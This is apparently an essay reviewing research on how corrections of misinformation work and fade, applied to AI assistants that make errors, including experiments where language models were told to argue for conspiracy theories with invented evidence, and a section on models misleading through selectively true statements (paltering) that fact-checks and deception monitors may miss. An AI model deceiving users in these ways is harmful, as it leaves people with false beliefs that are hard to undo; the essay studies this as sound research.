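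The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. They can resist the mistake by recalling where the statement came from or that someone has refuted it, but these details fade from memory faster than the familiarity does. Directing people's attention to accuracy can reduce or remove the effect. Labelling a statement false may not be enough, though. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which repeating false headlines made them seem truer later, even when the repeated headlines were labelled false.

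The first few repetitions of a claim raise belief in it the most. Swire and colleagues describe an experiment by DiFonzo and colleagues, who showed people rumours about campus life up to nine times. Belief rose with each repetition, but by less each time, roughly following a logarithmic curve. On a pure logarithmic curve, going from one presentation to two adds as much belief as going from five to ten.

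### Repeated errors and repeated retractions

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting false information in memory*, used the warehouse fire again to test whether an error that people have read several times is also harder to correct. As the economist Berk Özler describes the design in the World Bank's *Misinformation and its consequences*, six groups read the claim about the materials in the closet either once or three times, followed by zero, one or three retractions. A seventh group never read the claim. Participants answered questions about the fire ten minutes later.

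Without a retraction, people who had read the claim three times referred to it more than people who had read it once. A single retraction worked as well as three when people had read the claim once, but three worked substantially better than one when they had read it three times. In every case, people who had read the claim and its retractions still referred to it more than the group that had never read it.

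Repeating a retraction can therefore remove the extra influence that a false claim gains from being repeated, but it does not remove the influence that remains after the claim is stated once and retracted once.

Ecker and colleagues explain this asymmetry with a simple model in which people answer questions by drawing on memories at random. As a partial illustration, suppose each statement and each retraction leaves one memory, and a question brings back one of them. After one statement and one retraction, people recall the false claim half the time. After three statements and one retraction, they recall it three quarters of the time, and two more retractions lower that to half. But counting memories also predicts that after one statement and three retractions, people would recall the claim only a quarter of the time, whereas in the experiment the two extra retractions made no difference.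 The published model reproduces this result too, so it must involve more than counting.

In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues varied attention instead of repetition. Some participants had to remember a seven-digit number, as a distraction, while they read the claim, the retraction or both. If they had read the claim while distracted, the retraction reduced its influence equally well whether or not they were distracted again. If they had given the claim their full attention, a retraction they read while distracted had no significant effect. This is unfavourable for an assistant's users, who tend to read the answer to their own question carefully and may only skim a correction they did not ask for.

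The meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well after people have seen an error several times. According to Özler, Ecker and colleagues suggest that repetition has a stronger effect when it comes from several sources that seem independent. A single assistant repeating an error should therefore do less damage than several assistants making the same error, at least among users who realise that one system's repeated answers are not independent.

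### Does repeating a myth to correct it strengthen belief?

The correction "Milk does not help the body absorb iron" repeats the association between milk and iron. A reader who later remembers the association but forgets the "not" could believe the false claim more strongly than before. Researchers call this a familiarity backfire effect, and for some years many of them advised against repeating a false claim while correcting it because they feared this effect.

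The most influential evidence came from an unpublished 2007 manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which Swire and colleagues describe in detail. Some participants read a flyer that listed myths and facts about flu vaccination and labelled them as such. Immediately afterwards they could tell the two apart. Half an hour later they mistook 15 per cent of the myths for facts, but only 2 per cent of the facts for myths. They also had a less favourable attitude to the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer.

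These numbers do not show that the flyer increased belief in the myths, because, as Swire and colleagues point out, the 15 per cent cannot be compared with the share of myths that people believe without a flyer. The change in attitude is more suggestive, but it concerns a single, contentious subject, and readers who already distrusted vaccines may have been resisting the message. A 2005 experiment by Skurnik and others found that older adults were especially likely to remember claims as true three days after being warned repeatedly that the claims were false. But the experiment had no comparison group without warnings, and all of the claims were true, so participants had good reason to doubt some of the corrections.

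In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that corrections in realistic news articles could backfire, strengthening false beliefs among readers whose political ideology favoured those beliefs. Wood and Porter then tested corrections on dozens of polarised issues with thousands of people. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts and rarely backfired.

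Wise and colleagues did observe something like a backfire with chatbots. They had 336 people discuss US defence spending with a chatbot that was neutral or that argued for higher or lower spending on the basis of particular values. Some people whose values clashed with the chatbot's arguments became more committed to their original position. However, the conversations concerned preferences about spending and did not correct any false belief, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an assistant withdraws an error.

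Wahlheim and colleagues tested the familiarity theory more directly by varying what a correction repeats. Participants read false headlines and then one of three kinds of correction. One repeated the false detail and labelled it false, another gave only the true detail, and a third gave the false detail with its label and then the true one. Participants rated the headlines again immediately and either a week later (351 people) or a month later (369 people). The correction that left out the false detail did worst on the immediate test and after a week, though it should have done best if repetition were harmful. After a month it was level with the correction that gave only the false detail. The correction with both details led to the lowest belief in the false headlines after a week and after a month, but it also took twice as long to read, which may account for part of its advantage.

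One part of the data showed a possible backfire. Among people who did not confidently recognise that a headline had been corrected, belief sometimes rose above its starting level. This was clearest after corrections that gave only the true detail, so repeating the myth is unlikely to be the cause. These people may also have differed from the others from the start, for example by reading the correction less carefully or finding the headline more convincing. In the experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, about 10 per cent of participants believed the false claims more at the end of the month than before the correction, but ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and some would rise without any correction.

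Most researchers in this field now think that a correction can repeat the false claim, and often should, because the repetition makes clear what is being corrected. Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim (2022), in *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, describe the advice against repetition as the "once-prevailing view". The public broadcaster WPSU (2017), reporting on an experiment by Ecker with 60 undergraduates, relayed a warning that repeating a falsehood could do more harm than good if the audience does not already believe it. The earlier finding by Ecker and colleagues that a correction on its own can lower belief counts against this warning. The warning also seems less relevant to users who have already received the wrong answer, since the claim is not new to them.

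### Ten errors and one correction

Suppose the assistant tells the woman ten times in a month to take her iron with milk, as she asks about breakfast, side effects and when to take the next tablet. On the thirtieth day it tells her once that this was wrong. None of the experiments described here tested such a case. Ecker and colleagues repeated an error three times within one short text, and their participants answered the questions minutes later. What follows is an inference from those results and the others in this section.

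By the tenth repetition she would probably believe the claim more firmly than after the first, with most of the increase coming early in the month. The correction would still lower her belief on the day she reads it, and it is very unlikely to backfire. But it should leave more of the error in place than it would after a single wrong answer, since one retraction did not adequately counter even three statements of a claim. The month's delay might weaken the correction further, though the evidence for that is thin.

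The correction's effect would then begin to fade. Suppose, for illustration, that the correction reverses 0.6 of the rise in her belief on day 30. If its effect shrank as quickly as in the election experiments, where about half remained after a week, the reversal share would be about 0.3 by day 37. A rating taken only on day 30 would not show this decline.

There are also reasons to expect a better outcome. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error, as this one does. The correction would also probably surprise her after ten confident answers. In the experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who were more surprised by a correction regressed slightly less toward the false belief, although the relationship was very weak. She also has a personal reason to remember the correction, unlike readers of invented news reports.

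The assistant could improve her chances by naming the false claim, explaining the problem with calcium and telling her to use water. It should probably repeat the correction. The retraction experiment suggests that several corrections work better after several errors, and the studies of regression suggest spreading them over the following weeks, for instance by mentioning the mistake when she next asks about her tablets. To do that, the assistant would need to keep a record of the correction. If it has saved only a note that she takes her iron with milk, it may repeat the error in the next conversation.

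## A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories and was then corrected

In the experiments described so far, the false claim was a sentence or two that nobody defended. A chatbot can argue for a false claim at length, answer each doubt and make up evidence to suit the person it is talking to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much such arguments change people's beliefs and whether a correction reverses the change. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each discussed a conspiracy theory with a large language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

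### The conversations and the debrief

Participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, on topics such as the assassination of President Kennedy, the moon landings and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A model condensed each participant's description of the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

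The researchers told the model to build the most compelling case it could for a conspiracy theory and to speak as a confident expert, and they explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. The instructions for arguing against a theory were the same except for the target, including the permission to invent evidence. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o. Removing the safeguards was unnecessary, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the modified one did.

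Participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted between five and six minutes. Participants then rated the theory again on the same scale.

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory went through a two-stage debrief. First they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked with a fresh copy of the standard GPT-4o, which had the first model's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation, and had to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards participants rated the theory a third time.

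Costello and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a participant in Study 2 who was unsure whether the government releases chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o argued for it with fabricated evidence. It fell to 10 after the debrief, in which the second copy explained, among other things, that the trails are condensation. The reversal share was therefore 89 / 50, or about 1.8, though the researchers presumably chose this case because it was striking.

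### What the debrief reversed

The averages moved in the same direction, but by less. All changes in this table are in points on the 100-point scale, relative to the starting level, which averaged 55 in Study 1.

| Study and group | After the first conversation | After the debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, model argued for the theory | +13.6 | −5.8 |
| Study 1, model argued against it | −12.1 | no debrief |
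| Study 2, model argued for the theory | +11.9 | −3.2 |
| Study 2, model argued against it | −12.9 | no debrief |

The debrief lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1 and by 15.4 in Study 2. The reversal shares are therefore 19.2 / 13.6, or about 1.4, and 15.4 / 11.9, or about 1.3. (The published figures do not add up exactly, because the rises are adjusted for people's starting beliefs and the later changes are not. Using unadjusted figures throughout gives the same shares to one decimal place.)

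The debrief worked far better than the retraction in the fire experiments. Unlike that retraction, it gave reasons, addressed the particular claims each person had read, and let the person reply. It also disclosed that someone had set out to deceive them, whereas the fire investigator had only changed his mind. The experiments cannot show which of these advantages mattered, because every debriefed participant received all of them.

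Study 4 replaced GPT-4o as the persuader with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. The other three overwhelmingly produced falsehoods when told to, and they moved beliefs substantially in both directions. They wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as much as the standard GPT-4o had. GPT-4o still conducted every debrief, so an older model was rebutting the arguments of newer ones. Costello and colleagues conclude overall that corrections could reverse the effect of the false arguments.

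Participants in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the first conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The chatbot had a large effect on these posts when it argued against the theory but little effect when it argued for it, even though arguing for it raised belief. People may find a theory more plausible without being ready to say so in public. If so, a correction has less to undo in their posts than in their beliefs.

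### Whether the effect was "more than undone"

Costello and colleagues conclude from Study 1 that the debrief "more than undid" the effect of the false arguments, and participants whom the model first misled and then corrected did end 5.8 points below their starting level. But the other half of the participants, who heard only the case against the theory, ended 12.1 points below theirs, a drop 6.3 points larger. In Study 2, the difference was 9.7 points.

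This gap may be residual influence. The debrief contained evidence that would probably have lowered belief even in people who had not been misled. As a result, belief could return to its starting level or fall below it while some effect remained, as in the invented ratings about milk.

Another possible explanation for the gap doesn't require the false arguments to have had any lingering effect. The model that argued against a theory spent its whole conversation on that theory and on the participant's own reasons for half believing it, while the debrief model only had to rebut the false claims in a transcript. Suppose a documentary has left a woman half believing that the moon landings were staged. A model arguing against the theory would probably address the documentary, but the debrief model might never mention it if the persuading model had relied on other arguments. She would then end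 up more inclined to believe the theory than a comparable participant who had only heard the case against it, because nobody had addressed her original reason for believing it.

Other differences could hide residual influence instead of imitating it. Before the third rating, the misled participants had confirmed in writing that they had probably seen false claims. Some may have lowered their ratings to avoid looking gullible, or because they reasoned that a theory an AI has to lie to defend is probably untrue. In Studies 1 and 2, the people who heard only the case against the theory received no such disclosure and gave their last rating after one conversation instead of two. If the disclosure lowered ratings for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the true gaps are wider than 6.3 and 9.7 points.

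The comparison group is also flawed because the model arguing against the theory could lie too. Fact-checking classed 11.8 per cent of its claims as false in Study 1 and 4.5 per cent in Study 2. But in Study 3, where the instructions required truthful arguments, arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, so the lies probably explain little of the gap.

Study 4 comes closer to a fair test, because both halves of the sample had the corrective conversation and gave a third rating. But the two halves were corrected in opposite directions. For people who had heard the case against a theory, the correction rebutted false arguments for the correct view, which could raise their belief in the theory. A cleaner design would add people who discuss the theory with the debrief model without having heard the false case. If they ended at the same level of belief as people who were misled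 and then corrected, there would be no sign of residual influence.

The experiments also had no group that heard the false case and received no correction. Leaving people misinformed would have been hard to defend, but without such a group the researchers cannot tell how much of the 19.2-point fall the debrief caused. A belief that jumped during a five-minute conversation might fall somewhat on its own afterward. The researchers left out a group that had no persuasive conversation because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. That reasoning is reasonable for stable beliefs but weaker for beliefs that a chatbot has just raised.

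### A correction within minutes

The false arguments, the correction and the final rating all came in a single sitting, and the paper describes no later survey. The reversal shares of 1.4 and 1.3 were therefore measured at the most favourable moment, before any belief regression. If half the effect of the debrief in Study 1 wore off within a month, as happened with some of the false claims that Swire-Thompson and colleagues followed, the share would fall to about 0.7 and belief would be nearly 4 points above its starting level. This assumes the false arguments kept their full effect, which they might not. Belief a month later depends on which conversation's effect fades faster, and nobody measured how fast either one fades.

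The correction also came too soon for participants to tell a friend about the theory, read more about it or act on it, all of which a user misled for weeks could do.

The participants also had no firm views about their theory. The researchers chose such people because those already convinced or dismissive would have differed from one another in many other ways. The woman asking about iron tablets likewise had no settled opinion about milk. People who already lean strongly towards a false belief when an assistant confirms it are a different case, and Costello and colleagues list the entrenchment of existing believers as a topic for future work. The consent form had also told participants that information in the study might be inaccurate. This did not prevent the false arguments from working, but it may have made the later disclosure easier to accept.

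The third rating covered only the theory that the person had discussed. In Study 1, hearing the case for one theory also increased belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. It also raised general trust in AI by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people who heard the case against. The people the model misled rated its arguments as stronger, said it had given them more new information, and found it more collaborative. The researchers measured these effects only before the debrief. The debrief may well have eliminated the extra trust, since it revealed that the AI had lied. Its effect on belief in other conspiracy theories is harder to predict, because the second conversation addressed a list of specific claims rather than secret plots in general.

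### Misleading with true statements

In Study 3, 818 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, but its instructions no longer allowed it to make things up and said that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. A separate AI system with web access then scored the accuracy of the model's factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any claim that scored below 40 as false.

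In Study 2, when the model argued for a theory, 22.8 per cent of its claims were false. Under the truth rule, that share fell to 5.9 per cent. The model's arguments for a theory also became far less persuasive, raising belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, while its arguments against a theory worked about as well as before. In an earlier version of the paper, Costello and colleagues report that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. In many of these, it began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average.

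The 4.6-point rise is small, but it occurred even though nearly all the checkable claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model can pick suggestive facts, leave out the context that would make them look innocent, and put them together so that the reader draws the conclusion herself. A chatbot defending the chemtrail theory could truthfully say that governments pay for cloud seeding, that the trails behind aircraft sometimes last for hours, and that the US Army once sprayed a chemical over American cities to study how a biological weapon would spread. These statements would pass a fact-check even though none of them is evidence that airliners are spraying anything today.

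Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may not explain all of the rise in belief. A few false claims remained in Study 3, and one persuasive false claim can have more effect than many true ones. The earlier version of the paper reports that even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. But the researchers did not assign people to accurate or inaccurate conversations at random. The accurate ones may have concerned theories with more genuine facts to support them, which would be easier to argue for. Paltering therefore probably contributed to the rise, but the evidence does not show how much.

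Beliefs instilled by paltering are hard to undo because there is no false claim to retract. Each conversation in Study 1 contained about 13 concrete, checkable claims. At the false-claim rate for the model arguing in favour, three or four of them would be false, and the debrief could rebut those. The same calculation for Study 3 gives fewer than one. A debrief model that followed its instructions literally would therefore often find nothing to rebut, and the written disclosure would warn people about false or fabricated information when mostly true claims had misled them. Fact-checkers have the same problem because they judge claims one at a time, and automated monitors that look for deception in a model's output may have it too.

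An assistant can palter, or mislead with true statements, without anyone having told it to mislead. Suppose it had answered the question about iron tablets by saying that they often upset an empty stomach and that many people take tablets with a glass of milk. Both statements are true, but the woman would have taken her tablet with milk. Anyone who later searched the conversation for errors would find none. To put her right, the assistant would have to correct the conclusion she drew and add what it left out, that calcium hinders the absorption of iron. This amounts to giving an alternative explanation, but one that explains what the true statements add up to instead of replacing a false one. The assistant would have to work out what she now believes, which it can't do just by reviewing its own statements.

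Preventing false beliefs looks more promising here than correcting them. Adding one instruction removed most of the persuasive effect, and GPT-5.2 mostly declined the task. Neither safeguard helps people who have already been misled, and someone who wants to mislead can leave the instruction out.

### How long an AI's debunking lasts

The best reason to hope that a conversational debrief would last is the research these experiments grew out of. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed each person's reasons, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.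 By contrast, most of the fact-checks in the election experiments had no detectable effect left after little more than two weeks.

Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the 2024 study's authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The authors informed the journal, *Science*, and say that the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, but the article does not mention whether they measured beliefs again after a delay.

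In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Belief still fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect still lasted two months. Only the first experiment had follow-ups, after ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes only from those of its 748 participants, including controls, who came back. The finding is respectable but narrower than the size of the whole study suggests.

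Newer models have produced the same immediate fall in belief. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports it with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reduced belief in an experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic theory. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the experiment in its report *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The report's web summary calls the reduction durable, but the abstract gives only the difference from the control groups, not how long it lasted.

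The most detailed recent follow-ups are in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The experiments took place in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when little was known and theories were spreading fast. In each experiment, a conversation with one of Google's Gemini models lowered belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points, compared with a conversation about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

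One to two months later, the researchers surveyed the participants again, this time about different events. In an analysis of 270 returning participants after a second attempt on Trump's life, those who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, with 872 participants, but its results were weaker. Being assigned to the debunking conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. Participants assigned to it believed slightly less in a set of popular conspiracy theories, by 3.3 points, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

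Costello, Rabb and colleagues also ran a more sensitive analysis of whether the people whose beliefs had changed most during the first session still differed a month later. By this estimate, 12 per cent of the original change carried over to beliefs about the church shooting and 19 per cent to the popular theories. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that something else might have affected both the first change and the later answers.

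The 12 per cent figure measures how much of the debunking spread to a different theory about a different event, not how much of it lasted a month. Someone could remain fully convinced that the first shooting involved no plot and still suspect one in the second. The two-month result from 2024 is still the firmer evidence on whether debunking lasts for the same belief, but the people in that study already held the belief when they arrived, rather than getting it from a chatbot an hour earlier.

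These conversations used detailed arguments fitted to each person's reasons, and they changed beliefs for two months. Later experiments on debunking found that facts and evidence mattered most. An equally detailed and personal case for a false belief may last as long, and people in the 2026 experiments found the false cases slightly better argued than the rebuttals. The effect of a corrective conversation would then have to last as long as the effect of the deception. Costello and colleagues suggested in the earlier version of their paper that truth might have an advantage in producing lasting changes of belief, because the case against a theory more often produced very large shifts. In Study 1, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case in favour. But those ratings also came straight after the conversation,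 so they don't show whether the shifts lasted.

Even a lasting correction may leave the person no better prepared for the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge over a month whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Discussing an item with GPT-4o improved their accuracy by 21 per cent on average. But when they judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start, and the decline was clearest for fake items.

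## A chatbot that corrected its own mistake

In the conspiracy experiments, a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted what another copy had said. In everyday use, an assistant will more often have to withdraw its own claim in the same conversation and under the same name. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters who makes the correction.

### Drew, Dr. Kerry and a webpage

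The 120 participants, recruited online, each talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot introduced as friendly and interested in its users. The conversation had four phases. Drew began with small talk, asking about the person's day and favourite dish and mentioning that it liked Italian food. It then turned to health and made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim on a seven-point scale. The correction came after more small talk.

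A third of the participants got the correction from Drew, a third from a chatbot called Dr. Kerry that posed as an expert, and a third from a webpage. The corrections followed the "truth sandwich" format, which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. The correcting chatbot also presented the claim, asked why the person believed it, challenged those reasons with evidence and invited the person to reflect. Participants later rated Drew from 1 to 7 on trustworthiness and expertise.

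| Who made the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The drops in belief did not differ significantly, but Drew was rated significantly higher after correcting itself, by 0.7 to 0.8 points in both columns.

The three corrections did not differ significantly, but that does not show they worked equally well. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from Drew's correction being about 1.1 points worse than Dr. Kerry's to 0.7 points better. The advantage that Walter and Tukachinsky found for corrections from the source of the error could easily fall within that range.

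If the methods do change beliefs about equally, a provider can choose between them on other grounds. A study that measured only belief would not have shown the difference in trust, which affects how users treat the assistant's later answers and whether they come back. Self-correction also reaches the person who received the wrong answer, whereas a user has to find a correction on a webpage, which participants in the experiment did not have to do. But the same results give providers a commercial reason to discourage outside correction, because when a journalist or a rival's chatbot exposes an error, users may learn the truth just as well but think less of the assistant.

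### What the comparison leaves out

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. But nobody rated Drew's credibility before the error, so it may have fallen in all three groups, and least in the one where Drew corrected itself. Some people in that group said their trust had not fully recovered.

The study has no baseline for belief either. The false claims were common misconceptions, so many participants probably believed the spinach claim before Drew mentioned it. The fall of 2.79 points may therefore include belief that Drew never caused, and there is no way to calculate what share of Drew's effect the correction reversed. An uncorrected group would have shown how far ratings drift on their own. It would have been easy to justify, because the researchers gave everyone a thorough correction at the end of the survey.

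In the other two groups, Drew never admitted its mistake, so participants may have rated it lower for its silence rather than because the correction came from outside. Adding a group in which Dr. Kerry corrected the claim and Drew then agreed would help distinguish these explanations. A provider could easily combine an outside correction with an admission from the chatbot.

The main tests also cover only 102 of the 120 participants. The reported correlations imply groups of 33 for Drew, 33 for Dr. Kerry and 36 for the webpage, so 7, 7 and 4 people are missing from them, respectively. The article's main text does not explain why. If these people gave up or failed an attention check early on, their absence matters little. If the researchers excluded them for something they did after the correction, such as abandoning the questionnaire in annoyance, the groups may no longer be comparable.

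Two experiments with better comparison groups suggest that admitting an error does lower trust somewhat. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Participants then saw the CBC retract the story, a third party question it, both, or neither. The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.86 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.16 for the third party's challenge. It also lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points, compared with 0.06 for the challenge.

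Trust in the CBC fell at least as much after its own retraction as after the outside criticism, which looks like the reverse of Sen and Lee's result. But the third party only questioned the source of the story, while the CBC plainly withdrew it, and a reader who still believes a story has little reason to blame its publisher. For each point of improvement in belief, trust fell about a third as much after the retraction as after the criticism.

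In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser who, in half the conditions, overlooked an invalid choice. Every final schedule was correct, yet people trusted the adviser less when an error had been fixed along the way. It made no significant difference whether the adviser found the error in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or had an automatic AI flag it. If anything, trust fell most for advisers who corrected themselves unaided. With about 26 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference, and people may judge a human professional by different standards than a chatbot. Taken together, the evidence fits the view that advisers lose less trust when they correct their own mistake than when someone else exposes it, but still end up less trusted than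 if they had made no mistake.

### Did opening up to Drew make the correction work?

Sen and Lee's second main finding was that, among people whom Drew corrected, those who reported disclosing more about themselves changed their belief more, with a correlation of 0.38. In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee infer that a social connection with a chatbot strengthens a correction only when that same chatbot makes it.

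Their headline statistic is much more impressive than that correlation. A regression with four ratings of Drew and the conversation, including self-disclosure and social attraction (how pleasant people found Drew), has an R-squared of .825, meaning that the four ratings together account for 82.5 per cent of the variation in the outcome. Self-disclosure alone accounts for about 15 per cent (0.38 squared), so the other three would have to add an extraordinary amount.

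The likeliest explanation is technical. A regression normally includes an intercept, a constant that absorbs the average. The other statistics reported for this one match a model of 33 people without an intercept, although the article does not mention leaving it out. R-squared then measures variation from zero, not from the average, and nearly everyone's belief fell. The average fall was 2.79 points and the standard deviation 1.63, so the calculation runs:

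variation due to the average = 33 × 2.79² ≈ 257

variation between people = 32 × 1.63² ≈ 85

Guessing 2.79 for every participant would score 257 / 342, or about .75, without explaining anything about who changed more. That guess leaves 85 of the 342 unexplained, while the reported score of .825 leaves about 60. The reported model therefore accounts for 1 − 60/85, or about 30 per cent, of the differences between people. Four columns of random numbers would account for 12.5 per cent on average in a group of this size.

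The coefficients, 1.055 for self-disclosure and 1.039 for social attraction, are also odd. If they are standardised, values above 1 usually mean that the predictors overlap heavily. If they are in scale points and the model has no intercept, the average social attraction rating of 6.25 would by itself predict a fall of 6.5 points, when the largest possible fall on a seven-point scale is 6. Other ratings in the model must have cancelled most of that. Sen and Lee checked their result by testing all 126 combinations of three or four predictors from a list of eight, and the same two appeared in all the best models. This is not independent confirmation, because every model was fitted to the same 33 people.

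The simple correlation is a better guide but is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.64. It is significantly higher than the correlation in Dr. Kerry's group (*p* = .045). The article does not report this test for the comparison with the webpage group, but the same calculation gives *p* = .09. In an overall test, the link with self-disclosure differed significantly by type of correction (*p* = .028).

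Even if the link is real, the correction may have strengthened the bond rather than the other way around. Participants rated their bond with Drew after the correction, and those who found the correction convincing may have looked back on the whole conversation more warmly. Drew's correction also asked people to explain their reasoning and reflect. Those who engaged with it most would have told Drew more about themselves, and might also have changed their minds most. In the other groups, people engaged with Dr. Kerry or the webpage instead, so doing so would not have made them feel they had confided more in Drew. This would produce the observed pattern even if the earlier small talk had no effect. Having participants rate the bond before the correction would settle much of the question.

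Sen and Lee advise designers to build rapport, partly to prepare users for later corrections. The evidence is too thin to support this advice. They also cite research suggesting that a social connection makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation, so a friendlier Drew might have left users with more false beliefs to correct.

### One error, one sitting

The experiment tested a single error and measured its correction within the same session. Belief regression could change the ranking of the three methods, for example if people remember a friend's admission better than a webpage. The advantage in trust might also fade, or become a disadvantage after a third or fourth apology.

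The closest evidence on repeated errors is indirect, because it comes from a study of a bot that corrected other users' errors rather than its own. Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, showed parents mock Reddit threads in which users made false claims about the vaccine and a bot or another user corrected them. Parents who saw the bot make one correction had more accurate beliefs than parents who saw no thread (3.53 against 3.26 on a five-point scale). After a second false claim appeared, further corrections made no detectable difference to belief in either claim. But accuracy about the first claim stayed between 3.42 and 3.50, so the second false claim did not clearly undo the earlier correction.

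### Why an admission might weaken the correction

When an assistant tells the woman it was wrong about milk, it gives her a reason to doubt what it says next, including its advice to use water.

The effect of the admission depends on which answer she comes to trust less. Suppose she had no view about milk and thought the assistant was right 90 per cent of the time, so that after the first answer she put the claim at 90 per cent. If the admission leads her to treat the correction as only 70 per cent reliable, the odds in favour of the claim fall from 9 to 1 to 27 to 7, or 79 per cent, which is a reversal share of about 0.27. But if she applies the lower figure to the original answer as well, the two answers cancel out and she returns to 50 per cent, a reversal share of 1. The admission therefore weakens the correction only if she trusts the new answer less than the old one. She may well do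 so, because she accepted the old one before she had any reason for doubt.

Sen and Lee found no sign of a large effect of this kind, since people believed Drew's correction about as readily as Dr. Kerry's. Drew also gave evidence, which a user can weigh without relying on Drew. The woman, for example, could check what Drew said about calcium against the leaflet that came with her tablets.

Two larger experiments varied people's trust in an AI directly. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, GPT-4.1 tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Among people who received no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86, or 28 per cent less, among people who had first read that the model was biased against their political party, with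 details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive. The people who were warned wrote more and argued more, rather than tuning out.

So a direct attack on the source removed about a quarter of the correction's effect. An honest admission of error may do less harm. A milder notice, which said only that AI systems may be biased and are not definitive sources of truth, weakened the correction significantly less than the partisan warnings did. But neither message involved a mistake the user had believed, and such a mistake might be more damaging than any general notice.

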